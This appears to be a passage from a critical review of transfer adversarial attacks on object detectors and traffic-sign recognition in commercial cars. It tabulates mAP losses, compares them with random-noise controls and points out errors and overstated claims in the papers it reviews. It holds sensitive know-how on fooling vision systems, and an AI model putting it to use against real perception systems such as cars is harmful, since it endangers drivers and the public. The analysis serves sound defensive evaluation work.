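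| EBAD, querying YOLOv3 | **74.5** | **72.5** | 39.0 | 53.9 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| EBAD, querying Faster R-CNN | **69.3** | **67.1** | 36.0 | 47.4 | 16.7 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | **91.3** | 90.7 | 92.6 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 27.3 |
| OSFD from Faster R-CNN | 70.4 | **95.7** | 96.7 | 93.4 | 77.6 | 70.2 | 15.4 |
| OSFD from Mask R-CNN | 67.3 | 89.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 | **99.4** | 76.1 | 40.2 |
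| PhantomSponges | **16.0** | 17.2 | 18.8 | 18.4 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 2.3 |

Under CAA at strength 30, YOLOv3, one of the attack's two surrogates, lost 92.1% of its mAP, but YOLOX lost only 10.6% and DINO 3.8%. The average loss was 93.9% for the two surrogates and 25.2% for the other five detectors. The average over all seven is 44.8%, which doesn't measure the attack's effect under either white-box or black-box access.

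OSFD transferred much better. Images built on YOLOv3 reduced the performance of the six other detectors by 78.3% on average, not far below the 91.3% reduction for YOLOv3 itself. Images built on Faster R-CNN reduced the performance of FCOS slightly more than that of Faster R-CNN. These images reduced performance by more than 93% for those two detectors and DETR, which all have a ResNet-50 backbone, and by 15.4% to 77.6% for the four detectors with other backbones.

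DINO lost between 15.4% and 40.2% to OSFD, and it lost most when the surrogate was Mask R-CNN, which also has a Swin backbone. (The paper's text gives DINO's largest loss as 27.3%, but that is the result with YOLOv3 as the surrogate.) An attacker who knew nothing about DINO would have had no reason to choose Mask R-CNN. If they had tried all three surrogates on FCOS, DETR and YOLOX and kept the best, they would have chosen YOLOv3, which averaged 88.8% on those detectors, and DINO would have lost 27.3%. The 40.2% is a fair figure only for an attacker who knows or guesses DINO's backbone.

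Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers, but their figures only partly support this. CAA did more damage to DETR, which has a transformer head, than to FCOS or YOLOX, which have no transformer parts. Mask R-CNN, tested with a transformer backbone, lost 85.5% to OSFD images built on YOLOv3. Only DINO held up well against every attack, and it also had the highest clean score. Among the five detectors that CAA and EBAD did not use as surrogates, the three with the highest clean scores lost least to both attacks. Better detectors may therefore be harder to fool, regardless of architecture.

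The EBAD rows measure a modified version of the published attack, in which a surrogate replaced the queried detector. EBAD might do considerably better if it could query each target.

A second table in the paper separates the damage to finding objects from the damage to labelling them. Its Mask R-CNN row is identical to its FCOS row, even in the clean scores, which is probably a copying error. In the other rows, mislabelling transferred poorly. CAA at strength 30 reduced the share of objects that the detector both found and labelled correctly by 80.7% on Faster R-CNN, but by only 28.7% on DETR and 2.3% on DINO. These figures include any wrong label, not just the particular one that CAA tries to produce.

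### How much damage random noise does

The benchmark's main results don't include a test with random noise, so it is hard to know how much of a small loss, such as DINO's 3.8%, the attack caused. Nguyen and colleagues did run such a test. They built EBAD images from three groups of surrogates, with a perturbation budget of 10 steps out of 255, and always used a RetinaNet as the queried detector. They then tested the images, and copies with random noise up to the same limit, on a range of detectors trained on COCO.

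The table again shows the percentage of mAP lost, now for some of the detectors that EBAD neither used nor queried. GLIP and Grounding DINO are newer detectors that also learned from text paired with images.

| Target | Random noise | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | The same two, plus FCOS and SSD | YOLOv3 and GLIP (Swin-T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra R-CNN | 5.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 12.1 |
| DETR | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 12.5 |
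| YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| GLIP (Swin-L) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Over the 19 detectors that were unseen in both of the first two groups, the average loss was 4.0% from noise, 10.2% from the two-surrogate attack and 15.1% from the four-surrogate attack. Using more surrogates helped, but noise did a third as much damage to DETR as the two-surrogate attack, and about 60% as much to Grounding DINO. On the newest detectors, much of the apparent transfer may therefore be damage that any disturbance of that size would cause.

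In the third group, for example, the results mark RetinaNet as an unseen detector, although EBAD had queried it while building the images and so had used information from the target. RetinaNet lost 14.6%, more than any other detector marked as unseen in the group.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested every pairing of seven detectors as surrogate and target on 500 COCO images. The noise figures below come from the full set of 5,000 images, so they are only roughly comparable with these results.

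| Target | Loss when it was also the surrogate | Average loss with the six other surrogates | Loss from random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 22.8 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 43.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| RetinaNet | 27.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| FCOS | 18.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| DETR | 8.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| GLIP (Swin-T) | 14.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

In every row, noise did more than half as much damage as the average attack from another detector. Subtracting the noise damage leaves 1.3 to 5.3 points due to the attack. These may not be pure transfer results, because EBAD normally queries its target, and the default limit in these experiments was ten queries. But EBAD uses the target's replies to adjust the balance between surrogates, so they probably helped little when there was only one surrogate.

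The MobileNet version of YOLOv3 lost the most to attacks that used its own gradients and the least to attacks from other detectors. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that white-box and black-box robustness are not correlated. For DETR, white-box and black-box attacks did about the same damage, and images built on RetinaNet did slightly more (8.8%) than images built on DETR itself. As with gradient masking, a white-box attack that does no more damage than a transferred one is probably not the worst case.

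Small objects were more vulnerable than large ones. With two surrogates, for example, DETR lost 28.0% of its score on small objects and 17.5% on large ones. The noise results are not broken down by size, so they don't show whether small objects are more sensitive to the attack in particular or just to any change in the image.

A noise test is also fair only if the noise is as strong as the attack. If noise values are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the average change is 5, while an attack that moves every pixel value by the full 10 changes the image twice as much. EBAD's average change was about 10 at first and fell to around 5 after several iterations. The comparison may therefore be reasonable, but the paper does not give the distribution of the noise.

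### A claim of 98% success

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) makes a much stronger claim. Its abstract reports success rates of up to 100% for white-box attacks and up to 98% for black-box attacks. The success rates in its results are relative drops in mAP, not the share of images or objects on which the attack worked. For instance, when the mAP of the detector YOLOv8s falls from 33.26 to 2.93, the paper reports a success rate of 91.19%.

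"Black-box" here means that the attacker has no access to the target detector. The eight detectors were five sizes of YOLOv8 (from the smallest, YOLOv8n, to the largest, YOLOv8x), Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and a detector with a Swin-T backbone, all trained on COCO. Each served in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other seven.

The paper does not make clear which result the 98% refers to. The abstract gives it for black-box attacks, while the conclusion gives 100% for COCO images and 98% for VOC images. The largest drops for a detector other than the surrogate are 97.4% on COCO and 99.3% on VOC. The text also reports a drop of 73.61% for Swin-T on VOC, but that is the COCO figure. The VOC scores, 53.35 before the attack and 0.67 after, give a drop of 98.7%. Pham and colleagues repeat the error in the 2025 conference version.

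The words "up to" also leave out most of the results. These are the drops for five of the pairs, worked out from the published scores:

| Surrogate | Target | Drop on COCO | Drop on VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| YOLOv8x | YOLOv8n | 94.3% | 99.3% |
| YOLOv8x | Swin-T | 73.6% | 98.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8x | 65.1% | 69.1% |
| YOLOv8n | YOLOv8x | 26.2% | 98.0% |

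The best result on each set of images comes from a pair of closely related detectors. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet both have a ResNet-50 backbone here, and YOLOv8x and YOLOv8n are two sizes of the same design.

The last row is strange because images built on the smallest YOLOv8 removed 26% of the largest one's mAP on COCO but 98% on VOC, with the same two models and the same method. Images built on Faster R-CNN show no such jump. One possible explanation is that the YOLOv8 images for VOC were altered much more, but the paper gives no distortion levels for these results and does not compare them with random noise.

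Distortion matters here because the attack has no fixed perturbation budget. It repeats the step

$$x'_{i+1} = x'_i + \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x'_i}\cdot M$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size and $M$ limits the change to the areas inside the detected boxes. The attack stops when no boxes are left, when it runs out of iterations, or when it reaches a chosen level of distortion or success. Distortion is 1 minus the normalised cross-correlation of the two images, which measures how closely their pixel values rise and fall together. A uniform change in contrast would therefore count as no distortion at all, as long as no pixel values were clipped.

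Larger models took more distortion to fool. For one photograph of a bear, YOLOv8n took 0.04% distortion and YOLOv8x took 5.6%. Pham and colleagues find that images built on YOLOv8x transfer best overall and suggest that larger models produce more general perturbations. But if the transfer tests used the same stopping rule, the YOLOv8x images were probably also the most distorted, which would help them fool any detector.

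The evaluation also ignored detections with confidence below 0.50, so the same images might be less effective against a detector with a lower threshold.

The attack does transfer. Images built on Faster R-CNN reduce YOLOv8x's mAP by 65%, which is a large loss, and the two detectors have very different designs. But a more accurate summary of the COCO results is that images built on one COCO-trained detector reduce another's mAP by between 26% and 97%, at a confidence threshold of 0.50 and an unknown level of distortion.

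### Controls for a transfer test

A transfer test needs control images that are changed as much as the attacked ones, but without the attack. For a perturbation spread over the image, the control should be random noise with the same largest change and the same total squared change. A stricter control would add the perturbation made for one photograph to a different photograph, which keeps its strength and texture but not its fit to the scene. For a patch, the control is a plain patch of the same size in the same place. In the T-SEA experiments described earlier, a plain grey patch lowered average mAP to 75%, so an attack that lowered it to 70% would have had little more effect than the plain patch.

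The targets should differ from the surrogates in ways that the experiment can separate. With a ResNet-50 surrogate trained on COCO, for example, four targets would be enough to start with:

| | ResNet-50 backbone | Different backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on COCO | Target 1 | Target 2 |
| Trained on other data | Target 3 | Target 4 |

All the detectors in the last three studies belong in the top row, although GLIP and Grounding DINO had additional training data. Two of the studies tested on VOC photographs, which changes the test images but not the training data. The studies therefore show little about how attacks transfer to a detector trained on private data.

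The result for each surrogate also matters, not just the best one. OSFD's results on DINO, for example, range from 15.4% to 40.2% depending on the surrogate. Attacks that start from random noise should also be run several times, but none of the transfer tables in these three studies gives the variation between runs. For mAP, researchers can also estimate how much the choice of images affects the scores by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new test set from the original images with replacement, recomputing the scores, and repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If one attack beats another in nearly all draws, the difference is unlikely to come from a few unusual photographs.

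Research on image classifiers shows that a fairer test can change which attack performs best. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 23 transfer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Five of the attacks average gradients over altered copies of the image, and earlier papers had often compared such attacks using different numbers of copies. When all five used the same number, whether 1, 5 or 20, the earliest, DI, which randomly resizes and pads the image, beat the other four. Every attack improved with more copies, so some of the progress reported in earlier papers probably came from the extra copies rather than new ideas.

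The number of iterations also mattered. Three attacks that reuse gradients from previous steps reached their best results within 10 iterations, and running them longer sometimes made them transfer less well. An attacker can look for the best stopping point on a spare classifier, but not on the target.

AA, one of the attacks on internal features, transferred less well than plain PGD. Without the PGD baseline, AA's success on other models could have looked like evidence for the new method.

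Zhao and colleagues gave all the attacks the same L-infinity limit of 16/255, but the changes still differed greatly in visibility on perceptual measures. Every transfer attack was more visible than PGD. Some attacks may therefore transfer better partly because they change the image more within the same limit.

The ranking of attacks also varied with the target, so the best attack against one defence was not always the best against another. DiffPure, a defence that cleans images before classification and is claimed to have high white-box robustness, was vulnerable to some transfer attacks. A test on one or two targets could easily have missed this. Like the detector studies, however, this one used surrogates and targets trained on the same public data.

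### From public models to commercial products

Attacks that transfer between public models may not work on a product with its own training data, camera and software. The best evidence of this comes from cars that read traffic signs.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks on four commercial car models. Each of the 30 test combinations was run three times, and two combinations were successful (6.67%). The average success rate in the original papers was 51.6%. With only 30 combinations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22% if they were a random sample, but even 22% is less than half the original average.

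Some cars are still vulnerable, because the attacks that worked on them did so reliably. But attacks that worked on one system failed on most of the others.

Part of the reason may be a feature that the study calls spatial memorisation. Once the car has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past, even if the detector misses the sign in later frames. To hide a stop sign, an attacker therefore has to fool the detector for almost the whole approach. Suppose a sticker hides the sign in 95% of frames, and the car needs only one good frame to remember it. If the frames are independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all 60 frames is

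$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$$

An attack with an excellent success rate on single frames would then fail 19 times out of 20. The true figure would be different, because real frames are not independent and a car may need several detections. Memory instead helps attacks that create fake signs, because a brief false detection can stay in the system after the detector has stopped making it.

The 6.67% therefore depends on more than transferability. An attack could fail because the car's detector is unlike the surrogate, because the printed pattern looks different through the car's camera, or because the car has stored the sign from an earlier detection. A test on a complete car cannot easily separate these causes, but it does measure whether the attack works on the car, which is what matters to the driver.

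The earlier *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving, and describes this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The two studies are compatible because the older one shows that an attack designed for the purpose could fool a real product, while the newer one tests how often existing attacks work across several products. A success rate has to come from the second kind of study, with failures counted.

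Manufacturers could run a better transfer test than outside researchers can. They could build attack images using public detectors, without querying their own, then run the images through their private detector and compare the drop in performance with the drop caused by equally strong noise. Repeating the test with the car's tracking and memory software switched on would show how much protection comes from the detector and how much from that software.
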